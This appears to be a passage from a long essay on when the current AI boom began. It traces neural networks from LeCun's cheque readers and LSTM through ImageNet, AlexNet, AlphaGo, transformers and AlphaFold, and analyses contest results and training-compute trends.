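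LeCun's networks were convolutional. In an ordinary network, every unit in the first layer has its own weight for every pixel, so 100 units connected to a 16-by-16 image need 25,600 weights. A convolutional network uses small detectors, perhaps five pixels square with 25 weights each, and applies each one at every position in the image. The same detector can find a vertical stroke anywhere in the image, so the network doesn't need to learn vertical strokes separately for each position. Later layers combine strokes into larger shapes.

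A cheque is harder to read than a single digit, because people run their digits together. The cheque reader was also a product of the statistical turn, since it combined convolutional networks with a probabilistic model of the whole amount. The engineers trained the parts together, so that errors in the total could be used to correct the digit recogniser. NCR built the technology into its commercial machines in 1996. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, gives the system's workload as millions of cheques a month, while LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) put it at several million a day. At one point it read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

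Neural networks were already reading digits well on a large scale before 2000. But there are only ten digits, and each fits in a small image. When LeCun and others tried the networks on larger, more complicated images, the results were poor. Nobody could yet show that the same method would work on photographs of dogs, and many people reasonably concluded that it wouldn't.

### Long short-term memory

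Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory (LSTM), published in 1997, dealt with the fading error signal that Hochreiter had analysed in 1991. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and passes some information to the next step. During training, back-propagation carries the error backwards through all those steps, and each step multiplies it by some number. If the number is 0.9, only about 0.003% of the signal remains after 100 steps. If it is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold. In either case, the network has trouble learning that a word at the start of a paragraph matters at the end.

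An LSTM has memory cells that carry their contents forward by addition, so the error can travel back through a cell with almost no change. Small units called gates control what enters and leaves the cell, and the network learns how to set them. A later version added a gate for forgetting. The design dates from 1997, but it was still among the best available for several years in the mid-2010s, when Google used LSTMs for speech recognition and translation. Transformers then replaced them in most language work.

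### Deep Blue

The most famous AI event of the 1990s contributed much less to what came later. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined around 200 million positions a second on chips IBM had built for chess. The formula it used to score them, which its engineers and several grandmasters had worked out largely by hand, was useful only for chess.

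Later game programs still looked ahead, as Deep Blue did, but they learned to judge positions from data or from playing against themselves. Deep Blue is good evidence that the public still cared about AI in 1997. Dating the spring from it, though, means dating it from a success of the older approach, which was losing ground almost everywhere else in the 1990s.

### Pretraining and graphics chips

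By the 2000s neural networks were badly out of fashion. Timothy, who wrote the Understanding AI history, took an AI course at Princeton in autumn 2008, in his first semester as a graduate student, and came away with the impression that they were a backwater. *One Model to Rule them all* (2017), a thesis on language processing, describes roughly 1997 to 2006 as a winter and dates the current wave to the layer-by-layer training that Hinton and colleagues published in 2006.

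That method started without any labels. The first layer learned patterns in the raw data, and each later layer learned patterns in the output of the one before it. Back-propagation then adjusted the whole network for a particular task. The unlabelled training gave the network a sensible starting point instead of random weights, and it let researchers use unlabelled data, which is much cheaper to collect.

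The pretraining method did not last long. By 2012 researchers had better ways to train deep networks directly, and AlexNet did not use pretraining. The method's main effect may have been to persuade a few talented people that deep networks were worth another try. The broader idea of learning from unlabelled data before training for a particular task lasted longer, and large language models later depended on it.

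Nvidia also contributed with CUDA, software announced in 2006 that let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, hoped to sell it to scientists for jobs such as weather simulation. Investors hated the expense, and Nvidia's shares had lost 70% by the end of 2008. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech, and he was surprised by how well it worked. He told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, though the company refused when he then asked for a free one.

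### The making of ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, also without neural networks in mind. As a student she had built a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories and noticed that vision programs did better with more data and more variety. She had also read an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object, and she now wanted pictures of nearly all of them. She started with WordNet, a database of 140,000 English words, and kept only the nouns for visible, countable things, which left about 22,000 categories.

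Li planned to find candidate pictures with Google's image search and pay students to check them, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, cut the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final set, and the cost nearly exhausted the laboratory's money.

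A mentor warned Li that she had taken the idea "way too far". Most vision researchers were working on better algorithms with little data, and they doubted that existing programs could use so much more data. When Li presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, the organisers put it in the poster session. To attract attention, she started a contest that used a smaller set of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Eleven teams entered in 2010. Fewer entered in 2011, when the winner barely improved on the previous year's result, and Li began to wonder whether the sceptics were right.

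The results of the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet competitions suggested that more data did little for the methods most people were using. The dataset's value became clear in 2012, when a neural network trained on its images won the competition.

### A spring, or the preparation for one?

A defender of the 1990s date can argue that the 2010s only scaled up methods from that decade. AlexNet is the best example. Understanding AI finds few design differences between it and LeCun's networks of the 1990s. LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. LSTM and Schmidhuber's list of ideas from 1990 and 1991 also fit the argument.

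But the methods of the 1990s still had room for improvement. Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit network in modern software to see what had changed. According to Siji Weekly's *深度神经网络*, a summary of the experiment, he cut its errors by 60% with techniques developed since then, including the random noise that Bengio mentions. "Merely scale" is too strong, because better ideas made a large difference even on this small problem. Neural networks could already read digits, however, so the experiment can't show how much the newer ideas mattered for harder tasks.

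By contrast, IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* treats the 1990s as only preparation. It concludes that spring "had not yet arrived" because neither rule-based AI nor neural networks were fashionable by then, and the world did not have enough digital data to train networks for most purposes.

This is a little unfair to the mid-1990s. Haigh helped write a profile of Manchester University's AI group in 1994, when its professor called most of AI "thrashing around" but named neural networks as the most recent of perhaps three islands of success. Neural networks seemed new and exciting to students at the time, but they were one of several approaches. A 1996 textbook chapter listed artificial life, which included insect-like robots and programs that evolve, as one of the three main approaches to AI, alongside rules and neural networks. Russell and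 Norvig's textbook gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters. A well-informed reader in 1996 would have had no strong reason to expect neural networks to outdo the other approaches.

The turn to neural networks was still not obvious shortly before AlexNet. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church, who had helped lead an earlier revolution in the field, predicted that the 2010s might bring a return to the older, rule-minded style of research, because his own generation had solved most of the easier problems. Ten years later, Church and Liberman admitted that the change had come from neural networks instead.

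The record supports a 1990s spring in speech and language. Progress resumed, the number of people using the new methods rose sharply, and Church describes 15 years of fairly steady results and funding. It is harder to call this an *AI* spring, since IBM did not regard its speech work as AI. There is also a break between this spring and the present one, because neural networks eventually displaced the methods that had won in the 1990s, which were hidden Markov models, word counts and support-vector machines. Researchers still use big collections of data, test programs on examples the programs have not seen, publish the scores, and have programs learn language by predicting words.

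For neural networks, the 1990s look more like a false start. Researchers had a real product and several of the right ideas, but interest fell again once the networks failed on larger problems. The early 1990s are a defensible date for the revival of machine learning, but at least ten years too early for deep learning.

### Could the revival have come sooner?

Building AlexNet in the 1990s would have required faster chips, more than a million labelled pictures and somewhat better training methods. Collecting the pictures would have been harder without Google image search or Mechanical Turk, but a rich sponsor could have hired people to find and label them, much as DARPA paid for speech data. The chips were a bigger problem. No processor of the early 1990s came close to a 2012 graphics card, so the sponsor would also have had to pay for an enormous supercomputer.

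Companies sometimes pay for methods before the conditions are right. IBM committed to speech recognition methods that needed large amounts of data when there was hardly any machine-readable text, because it wanted a reason to sell bigger machines. Bell Labs had a similar interest in neural networks and even designed special chips for them. But the next step would have cost vastly more than a digit reader, and the evidence at the time suggested that it would fail. One reader of the Understanding AI history commented that the conventional wisdom was right about the separate parts, which didn't work until someone put them together.

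Speech researchers had shared datasets from the 1980s and companies willing to pay, yet neural networks took over only after Hinton's group had graphics chips to train them on. This suggests that computing power was the main obstacle in speech recognition, though training methods had also improved in the meantime. LeCun (2019) likewise says in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software have greatly influenced progress in neural networks. He has also complained that people find ways to dismiss good ideas when computers are too slow and nobody can repeat an experiment.

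A change in attitudes could have made a smaller difference. By 2010 the ImageNet contest was running, anyone could program a graphics chip, and Hinton had been telling people to do so for a year. A team with enough faith in neural networks might have won the first contest, perhaps with a smaller network than AlexNet, which would have moved the famous date from 2012 to 2010.

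## Contest results and breakthroughs, 2009 to 2020

Neural networks were already setting records in speech, handwriting and language modelling in 2010, but these fields attracted less notice than work on photographs. The 2012 ImageNet contest then convinced most of the people who had ignored neural networks. The scores from these years clearly show how good the new methods were, but they are much weaker evidence of when progress sped up.

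### Records before AlexNet

In 2009 speech recognisers still used hidden Markov models, much as IBM's had in the 1970s. One part of the program scored how well each slice of sound fitted each state of the model, and researchers in Toronto replaced only that part with a deep neural network. Their network did well on a small standard test, and Microsoft, Google and IBM soon tried deep networks on harder ones.

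*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reviews the results of all four groups. On recorded telephone conversations, the older kind of system got 27.4% of words wrong and the deep network 18.5%. The older system needed 2,000 hours of training speech to do about as well as the network did with 309. Depth also reduced errors. Of two networks with 45 million weights each, the one with a single layer between input and output got 25.7% of words wrong and the one with seven got 19.6%, before some final adjustments.

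The gains were smaller on other tasks. On broadcast news, the error rate fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%. The reviewers were assessing their own method, so they may have been generous to it. But Google's older voice-input system had trained on far more speech than the network that beat it, which if anything favoured the older system.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) set a new record for recognizing handwritten digits. Their best network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the previous best method. It was a plain network trained with ordinary back-propagation, without convolution or pretraining. They added distorted copies of the training digits and trained the network on a graphics card, which was about 40 times faster than a normal processor. Training took 114.5 hours and would have taken roughly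 six months on a normal processor.

An old, simple method had surprisingly beaten much more elaborate ones, though it classified only four more digits correctly. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that better hardware might matter more than better algorithms.

In February 2012, months before AlexNet, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber published *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. They trained several convolutional networks on differently processed copies of the same images and averaged the answers. With 35 networks, their system misread 23 digits, compared with about 20 for people. On traffic signs, it made half as many errors as people and a third as many as the next-best program. They estimated that processors had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s and that graphics cards added another factor of 50 to 100. Together, these give a speedup of at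 least three million times, more than the million-fold increase that Dean thinks neural networks needed.

The standard language models in 2010 still counted short runs of words, as IBM's had. *Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, 2010) instead used a recurrent network, which can carry information forward from any earlier word. This cut perplexity on newspaper text from 221 to as low as 112. Word errors in speech recognition fell less, from 13.5% to 11.1%, because the model could only be used to rank transcripts that another program had proposed. Even the best of those transcripts would have left 6.1% of words wrong.

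Mikolov and colleagues needed several weeks to train their largest models on 6.4 million words. But on recordings of meetings, a network trained on 5.4 million words slightly outperformed a model based on counts from more than a billion words. The network's training text came from similar conversations, which must have helped. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Mikolov, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) reported a larger test, in which a recurrent network trained on almost a billion words again did best.

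| Task | What the score counts | Earlier method | Deep or recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2010 | Digits wrong | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Newspaper text read aloud, 2010 | Words wrong | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| Telephone conversations | Words wrong | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Google voice input | Words wrong | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| Handwritten Chinese characters, 2012 | Characters wrong | 10.01% | 6.5% |
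| Small photographs in ten categories, 2012 | Photographs wrong | 18.50% | 11.21% |

### What AlexNet did

Each photograph in the ImageNet contest had one official label but might show several things, so a program could give five answers and was counted correct if any of them matched. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the best error rates as 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the Toronto team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton got 16.4% with AlexNet. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, got 26.2%.

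The other leading teams worked in two stages. Researchers designed formulas to measure things like edges and colours, and a fairly simple classifier then learned to sort photographs by those measurements. AlexNet instead learned everything from the pixels. Its first five layers were convolutional, and its last three were fully connected layers that combined their output to choose a category.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe AlexNet's design in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Much of the design was meant to shorten training. Older units responded along an S-shaped curve that flattened out for large inputs, where they learned very slowly. AlexNet's units passed on positive inputs unchanged and turned negative ones into zero. In a smaller test, a network with such units learned six times faster than one with the older kind. The team also split AlexNet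 across two gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, but training still took five or six days.

A network with 60 million weights can easily memorise its training pictures instead of learning what cats look like. To prevent this, the team trained it on shifted and mirrored versions of the 1.2 million photographs. At each training step they also switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers, so that no unit could rely on particular others. Bengio credits this random noise as part of the better training method.

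Few of these parts were new in October 2012. Cireşan and colleagues had already used convolutional networks, graphics cards, distorted images and averaging. But their images were tiny, and their tasks had few categories, except for Chinese character recognition. AlexNet showed that the same approach worked on a thousand kinds of object in full-sized photographs, where many vision researchers had expected it to fail.

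Some sources give AlexNet's error as 15.3% and others as 16.4%, and both are right. A single network got 18.2% of the photographs wrong, and averaging the answers of five networks reduced this to 16.4%. Adding two more networks, first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images, reduced the average's error to 15.3%. Because the lower figure depends on extra training data, 16.4% is fairer to compare with other entries. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so averaging alone doesn't explain AlexNet's lead.

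### How many years of progress?

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tested whether AlexNet was a discontinuity, meaning a jump above the earlier trend. It measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives three answers, because there are three reasonable ways to measure progress.

The simplest estimate of how early AlexNet arrived uses the raw error rate of the ImageNet contest winners, which fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, a 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet arrived about 3 years earlier than that trend would have predicted.

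But a percentage point is harder to gain when few errors remain. The logarithm of the error rate accounts for this by treating equal percentage reductions as equal progress. The error rate fell by 8.5% in the first year and 36.4% in the second. On the logarithmic scale, the second drop equals about 5.1 years of progress at the first year's rate. Because it took only one year, it put progress about 4 years ahead of that pace.

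The average number of photographs per mistake, which is the reciprocal of the error rate, rose from 3.55 to 3.88 and then to 6.10. The second increase was 6.7 times the first, which put results about 6 years ahead of the earlier pace.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts a jump as substantial only if it exceeds ten years of progress, and AlexNet falls short on all three measures. Nuclear weapons, by comparison, represented a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per unit weight of explosive. Chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 contain no jump of more than ten years.

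"The earlier rate" comes from only one year of progress, and two data points cannot show whether the trend was linear, curved or stepped. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier trend ambiguous. The contest also changed 321 of its 1,000 categories between 2010 and 2011 and another 90 before 2012. The table repeats the calculation with slightly different inputs.

| Inputs | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
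|---|---|---|---|
| Contest results, as AI Impacts used them | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| AlexNet at 15.3% instead of 16.4% | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 7.1 years |
| All three results on the 2010 photographs (28.2%, 25.7%, 17.0%) | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 2010 winner one point better (27.2%) | 5.7 years | 7.6 years | 10.1 years |
| 2010 winner absent (33.6%) | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |

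The third row removes the problem of changing categories, and the result hardly changes. The last two rows raise more doubt. If the 2010 winner had done one point better, the jump would exceed ten years on the reciprocal measure. If that team, from the electronics company NEC, had not entered, the best score of 2010 would have been a Xerox team's 33.6%. Xerox won in 2011 with 25.8%, which would have been an improvement of 7.8 points in a year, so AlexNet's 9.4 points would hardly have stood out.

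On raw error, AlexNet could not have jumped more than ten years ahead. A program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have gained 25.8 points, which is 10.75 years of progress at the earlier rate, or a jump of 9.75 years. So we learn very little from the result "less than ten years". AlexNet's lead over its rivals in 2012 was certainly not chance, since the contest had a huge number of test images. But the calculation can't show how far AlexNet departed from the earlier trend, because there was hardly a trend.

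### A faster pace after 2012

AlexNet may matter more for starting a period of faster progress than for the size of its own gain. The best contest error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports 4.49% in 2015 for ResNet, a network from Microsoft. Relative to the year before, the error fell by 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012 with AlexNet, and 29%, 43% and 33% in the next three years.

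The error rate fell proportionally more in 2014 than it did with AlexNet in 2012, so 2012 looks like the first year of a faster pace. The evidence for a slower pace before 2012 still comes only from 2011, and the ResNet figure is for one network on the validation images, which isn't quite a contest score, but four fast years in a row are stronger evidence of a change in pace than one would be.

Part of the change came from researchers switching to neural networks. Russakovsky and colleagues count 21 teams across the first three contests, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. The great majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks. According to a later prologue to the AlexNet paper, the leading computer vision conference had earlier rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The Toronto team's win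 made such objections hard to sustain and attracted more researchers, which probably sped up progress.

Improvement was less dramatic on other tasks in the same contest. From 2011 the organisers also asked programs to draw a box around the object they had named. The lowest error rate on this task fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 34.2% in 2012, 29.9% in 2013 and 25.3% in 2014. AlexNet's team won it easily in 2012 too, but the relative reductions from year to year were only 20%, 13% and 15%. From these figures alone, a historian would probably describe steady improvement.

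The comparison with people also needs care, because the test rewards knowing a list of 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds, and nobody does this for a living. AI Impacts gave the naming task to five volunteers, whose median error was 19%, so AlexNet beat a typical amateur. ResNet beat the best trained annotator, who got 5.1% wrong, three years after AlexNet. The programs' accuracy also varied between categories, with water bottles among the hardest. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best entry for each category from 2012 to 2014 and found no errors in 121 categories, but an accuracy of 59% in the worst.

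### Beyond photographs

ResNet had 152 layers to AlexNet's eight. Stacking more layers had made networks harder to train, so Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft added shortcuts around small groups of layers, which add each group's input to its output. Each group then has to learn only a correction to its input, and the error signal can travel back along the shortcuts. LSTM's memory cells had used addition for much the same reason in 1997.

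The London company DeepMind applied deep networks to Atari video games, first in 2013 and on a larger scale in 2015. Its program received only the pixels and the score. It tried moves and learned to predict how many points each would eventually bring. Earlier game programs usually relied on features that people had designed for each game, but DeepMind used one design for 49 games and trained it afresh on each. The program reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them, but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must do many things correctly before earning any points.

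Winning at Go was a much bigger achievement, because the game has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's kind of search. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and combined them with the random sampling that had transformed computer Go in 2006. It beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 the following March. Many experts had expected a win over a top player to take another decade. In 2017 a successor that had learned only by playing against itself won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee.

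Machine translation relied mainly on methods descended from IBM's work until the middle of the decade. In 2016 Google began to replace them with stacks of LSTMs, which processed a whole sentence before producing the translation word by word. Human judges found about 60% fewer errors on average, though the test used simple sentences without context.

An LSTM has to work through a sentence in order, so it can't take full advantage of graphics chips, which do many calculations at once. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets every word draw directly on every other word, so a computer can process all the words of a training sentence together. It scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test that compares translations with human ones, about two points above the best earlier system, after training for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. The speed mattered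 more than the higher score because it made much larger models practical.

Google's BERT (2018) used transformers to revive pretraining. It learned to fill in missing words in a large amount of unlabelled text, and then needed only a little further training for each task. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, it scored 80.5, 7.7 points above the previous best. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which had 175 billion weights, could often do tasks without the further training. Users described a task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples, and the model continued the text. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it got 86.4% right, compared with a previous best of 68%. It did worse on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, scoring 71.8 against 89.0 for the best model trained on the tasks themselves.

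DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. It competed in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. From 2006 to 2016, the winners' typical score on the hardest proteins was about 40 out of 100 or lower. The first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and the second, which used ideas from the transformer, reached 87 in 2020.

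The protein results are better evidence of a break than AlexNet's results. CASP had a long record before deep learning arrived, and the organisers chose the task decades before anyone knew which method would do well on it. The proteins differ from year to year, but that is unlikely to explain why scores doubled after ten years of little change.

### Does breadth make a better case?

Lists of milestones compiled afterwards contain mostly successes. A list of the decade's contests drawn up in 2010 would have included more disappointments. DARPA also ran a contest for disaster robots, the lack of which Minsky had complained about in 2011. In the 2015 final, only three of more than twenty teams completed all eight tasks, which included driving a car, opening a door and climbing stairs. The fastest robot needed about 45 minutes, and many fell over. The contest took place between the Atari results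 and ResNet, but histories of the golden decade rarely mention it.

Contest scores also make methods suited to scored tasks look stronger than they are. Labeled photographs, games with points and translations with reference answers all give a network a clear error to learn from. Results in this period were strong where a great deal of data or a simulator was available, and much less consistent elsewhere.

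Even so, the breadth of the successes is a better argument for treating the 2010s as a distinct decade than any single jump. One decision by NEC's team in 2010 could have made AlexNet's jump look trivial, but it has no bearing on the results in speech, Go or proteins. The successes came in tasks that had previously had little in common, and networks trained by back-propagation now led in all of them.

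The ten breakthroughs all used the same basic method and much the same chips, and some involved the same people. Sutskever, for example, co-wrote the papers on AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3. The breakthroughs are therefore closer to one discovery than to ten separate confirmations that AI had sped up. The discovery was that large networks work when there is enough data and computing power, and researchers then applied it in one field after another.

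The 1990s also had some breadth, so the difference between the two periods is partly one of degree. Statistical, data-driven methods took over speech recognition, translation and parsing within about a decade. These changes stayed mostly within language, whereas the later advances reached images, games and molecular biology.

The breadth of these results is less helpful for dating the start of the spring, because deep networks overtook their rivals at different times in different fields. They did so in speech between 2009 and 2012, in photographs in 2012, in Go in 2015, in translation around 2016 and in protein structure in 2018. A researcher could reasonably name any of these years as the start, depending on the field. AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3, which were among the largest advances on the list, both appeared in 2020, so nothing on the list suggests that the run was ending.

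## Training compute and other measured inputs

The ImageNet contest had run for only two years before AlexNet won it, which is too short a record to show a trend. Records of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, go back to the 1950s. Researchers can measure the training of a perceptron and a modern language model in the same unit, so this is one of the few series in which they can look for a breakpoint. They find one around 2010, when growth became several times faster. They can't determine the exact year from the data, though, and much of the acceleration came from higher spending on training.

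### How to estimate training compute

Papers often leave out the total, so researchers estimate it. They can count the operations that the network's design requires, or work out how many the hardware could have performed. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* does both for AlexNet. Labelling one photograph took about 0.75 billion steps, each a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections to the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing an answer, so training on a photograph costs three times as much as labelling it. AlexNet went through its 1.2 million photographs 90 times:

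1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 490 quadrillion operations

Estimating from the hardware gives nearly the same total. AlexNet's two graphics cards could each perform 1.58 trillion operations a second and ran for about five and a half days. If they averaged a third of their top speed, as OpenAI assumed, together they performed about 500 quadrillion operations.

Most estimates are rougher than this. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three for systems since 2012 and within a factor of ten for older ones. According to *Estimation*, the research institute Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, the figure for GPT-4 is speculative and could be about 31 times too high or too low, because it rests on second-hand reports. When Epoch AI has little other evidence, it infers a model's compute from its test scores. Such estimates can't show whether more compute leads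 to better scores, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of that kind of analysis.

These errors matter less for recent systems because compute has grown so quickly. A threefold error misplaces a system by about nine months at the growth rate of the 2010s, while a tenfold error misplaces it by nearly six years at the slower rate before 2010.

### A change of slope

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to divide AI's history by compute. It covers 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. Each had to learn from data, be tested in reported experiments, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or recognised historical importance.

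Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21.3 months, close to the rate of Moore's law. At that rate, it grows roughly 50-fold in ten years. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled about every 5.7 months, which gives roughly 2 million-fold growth in ten years. The gap is too large to be explained by uncertainty in the estimates. Within the margins of error, the fastest early growth gives about 130-fold in ten years, and the slowest later growth gives about 10,000-fold.

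Sevilla and colleagues also identify a separate group of very large systems, built by companies with big budgets and beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015. These systems used at least roughly 100 times as much compute as the main trend would suggest, and the compute used in this group doubled about every ten months. The division between the groups is shaky because the researchers first picked out the large systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that selected them. They say they are not confident in the division.

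The AI winters do not show up in these figures. OpenAI extended its analysis back to 1959 and found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012. It concluded that winters and periods of excitement had only a small effect. This makes sense if researchers spent roughly similar amounts on each experiment and simply got faster machines. The compute record also shows no spring in the 1990s, even though statistical methods were then taking over speech and language research.

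### 2010 or 2012?

People usually date the start of the deep learning era to AlexNet, but Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010. In an appendix, they discuss three features people associate with AlexNet: its large size, its training on graphics cards, and its wide margin over traditional methods.

Earlier systems had some or all of these features. Researchers had pointed out the value of graphics cards for machine learning by 2005 and had trained convolutional networks on them by 2006. In 2009, Raina and colleagues used them to train a network with 100 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. By 2010, Cireşan's group was using networks with up to nine hidden layers. The language model of Mikolov and colleagues and Cireşan's systems for recognizing digits and traffic signs set records before AlexNet did. Speech researchers also came to accept deep networks between 2009 and early 2012.

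The appendix uses 2010 because researchers by then commonly trained large models on graphics cards, a few deep networks were already highly competitive, and the date fits developments in speech recognition. This is a good argument against treating 2012 as the year deep learning was invented, but it supports 2010 in particular less strongly, since the evidence runs from 2005 to early 2012 and 2010 is a sensible compromise. A defender of 2012 could reply that no earlier system had won by ten percentage points on a task that most vision researchers thought was beyond neural networks.

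The compute figures can't settle whether the new era began in 2010 or 2012. Sevilla and colleagues find a change in the growth rate of training compute but no sudden jump, and the doubling time is 5.6 months if the era starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012. Only seven of their systems date from the two years in between, so moving the boundary was unlikely to change the estimate much.

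AlexNet didn't use an unusual amount of compute either. In Epoch AI's list of notable models since 2010, it ranks below a Google network published two months earlier, which learned to recognise cats and faces from YouTube videos. AlexNet used about nine times as much compute as Mikolov's 2010 language model, while the overall trend would have given about 18-fold growth in those two years.

### OpenAI's faster trend

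OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 onwards. It increased 300,000-fold from AlexNet to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase.

Most of this growth came from using more chips at once. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight graphics cards, because few laboratories could train on more. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 cards. After that, new methods and specialised chips let researchers spread some kinds of training across many more chips.

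Sevilla and colleagues find that training compute doubled every 3.7 months over almost the same years, so the two studies broadly agree on what happened between AlexNet and the end of 2017, but they interpret it differently. From then until early 2022 the doubling time was 4.5 months, but a single trend line through the whole period gives 5.7 months. This is longer than in either part because the line for the later years starts about 20 times lower than the earlier line ends. A few very large game-playing systems near the end of the earlier period tilted its line upwards.

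Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the largest systems separately. They think OpenAI combined an ordinary trend with a new group of expensive projects, which produced a growth rate that neither would sustain for long. Their reading fits the later data better. At OpenAI's rate, compute would grow about 42 billion-fold in ten years, which nobody could have paid for.

The debate's most famous number, 300,000, now looks wrong as well. Epoch AI currently estimates that AlphaGo Zero used only about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute. The pre-2018 system on Epoch's list that used the most compute is Google's 2016 translation program, at about 14,000 times AlexNet. Measured from AlexNet to that program, the doubling time is 3.5 months, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. But nothing on the list exceeded the translation program until May 2018, and measuring to that date gives 4.7 months. With so few record-breaking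 systems, the doubling time depends heavily on the choice of end point.

In 2021, Alex Lyzhov argued that growth in training compute had stalled, partly because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. The revised figures put that ratio at nearly 500. They also show a less abrupt start to the large-scale era, because a language model from December 2014 used almost as much compute as the first AlphaGo did ten months later.

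### A million times the computing power of 1990

Dean thinks neural networks needed a million-fold gain in computing power after 1990, and Moore's law supplied only a small part of it. At the rate Sevilla and colleagues measured, that part was even smaller, about 1,100-fold by 2008. Graphics cards sped up one neural network nearly twentyfold in 2004, but even Raina's larger speedup of 2008, combined with the 1,100-fold gain, falls short of a million-fold by a factor of about 12. Researchers could make up the difference by using several chips and training for longer, as AlexNet's team did. Google's system used many machines and allowed networks about 100 times larger than earlier ones.

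The trend lines for compute actually used are another check on Dean's claim. On those trends, a typical milestone system in 1990 used very roughly 80 billion operations, so a million times as much is 80 quadrillion. Mikolov's language model came close in 2010, with 54 quadrillion. AlexNet went well past that level in 2012, and the typical milestone system reached it around the end of that year. The early estimates are poor, so this calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But it suggests that Dean was about right on the amount and two to four years early on the date, at least if "having" the computing power means using it.

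### Counting weights instead

Model size gives a different date for the change, 2018. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) counts the parameters of 238 notable systems, which for neural networks are mostly adjustable weights. The number of parameters doubled about every 39 months from 1952 to 2018, then began to double every four months. The growth rate did not change in 2010, and there was no jump in 2012.

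The sudden growth was mostly in language models. Sevilla and colleagues summarise an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which found a break in the trend in language model size between 2016 and 2018. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that this date differs from the one for compute because language models have many weights relative to the compute they use, and because researchers were becoming more interested in language. Convolutional networks, by contrast, do a lot of arithmetic with few weights.

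The four-month figure probably overstates the change. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any previous language model, and several laboratories then built models of a similar size or larger. Without models of more than 70 billion weights, the doubling time is eight months, which is still far shorter than before 2018.

Compute is a better measure than parameter count for comparing periods, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation a network does. Parameter counts are more useful as evidence that language models became a different kind of project around 2018, several years after image recognition had changed.

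### Better algorithms

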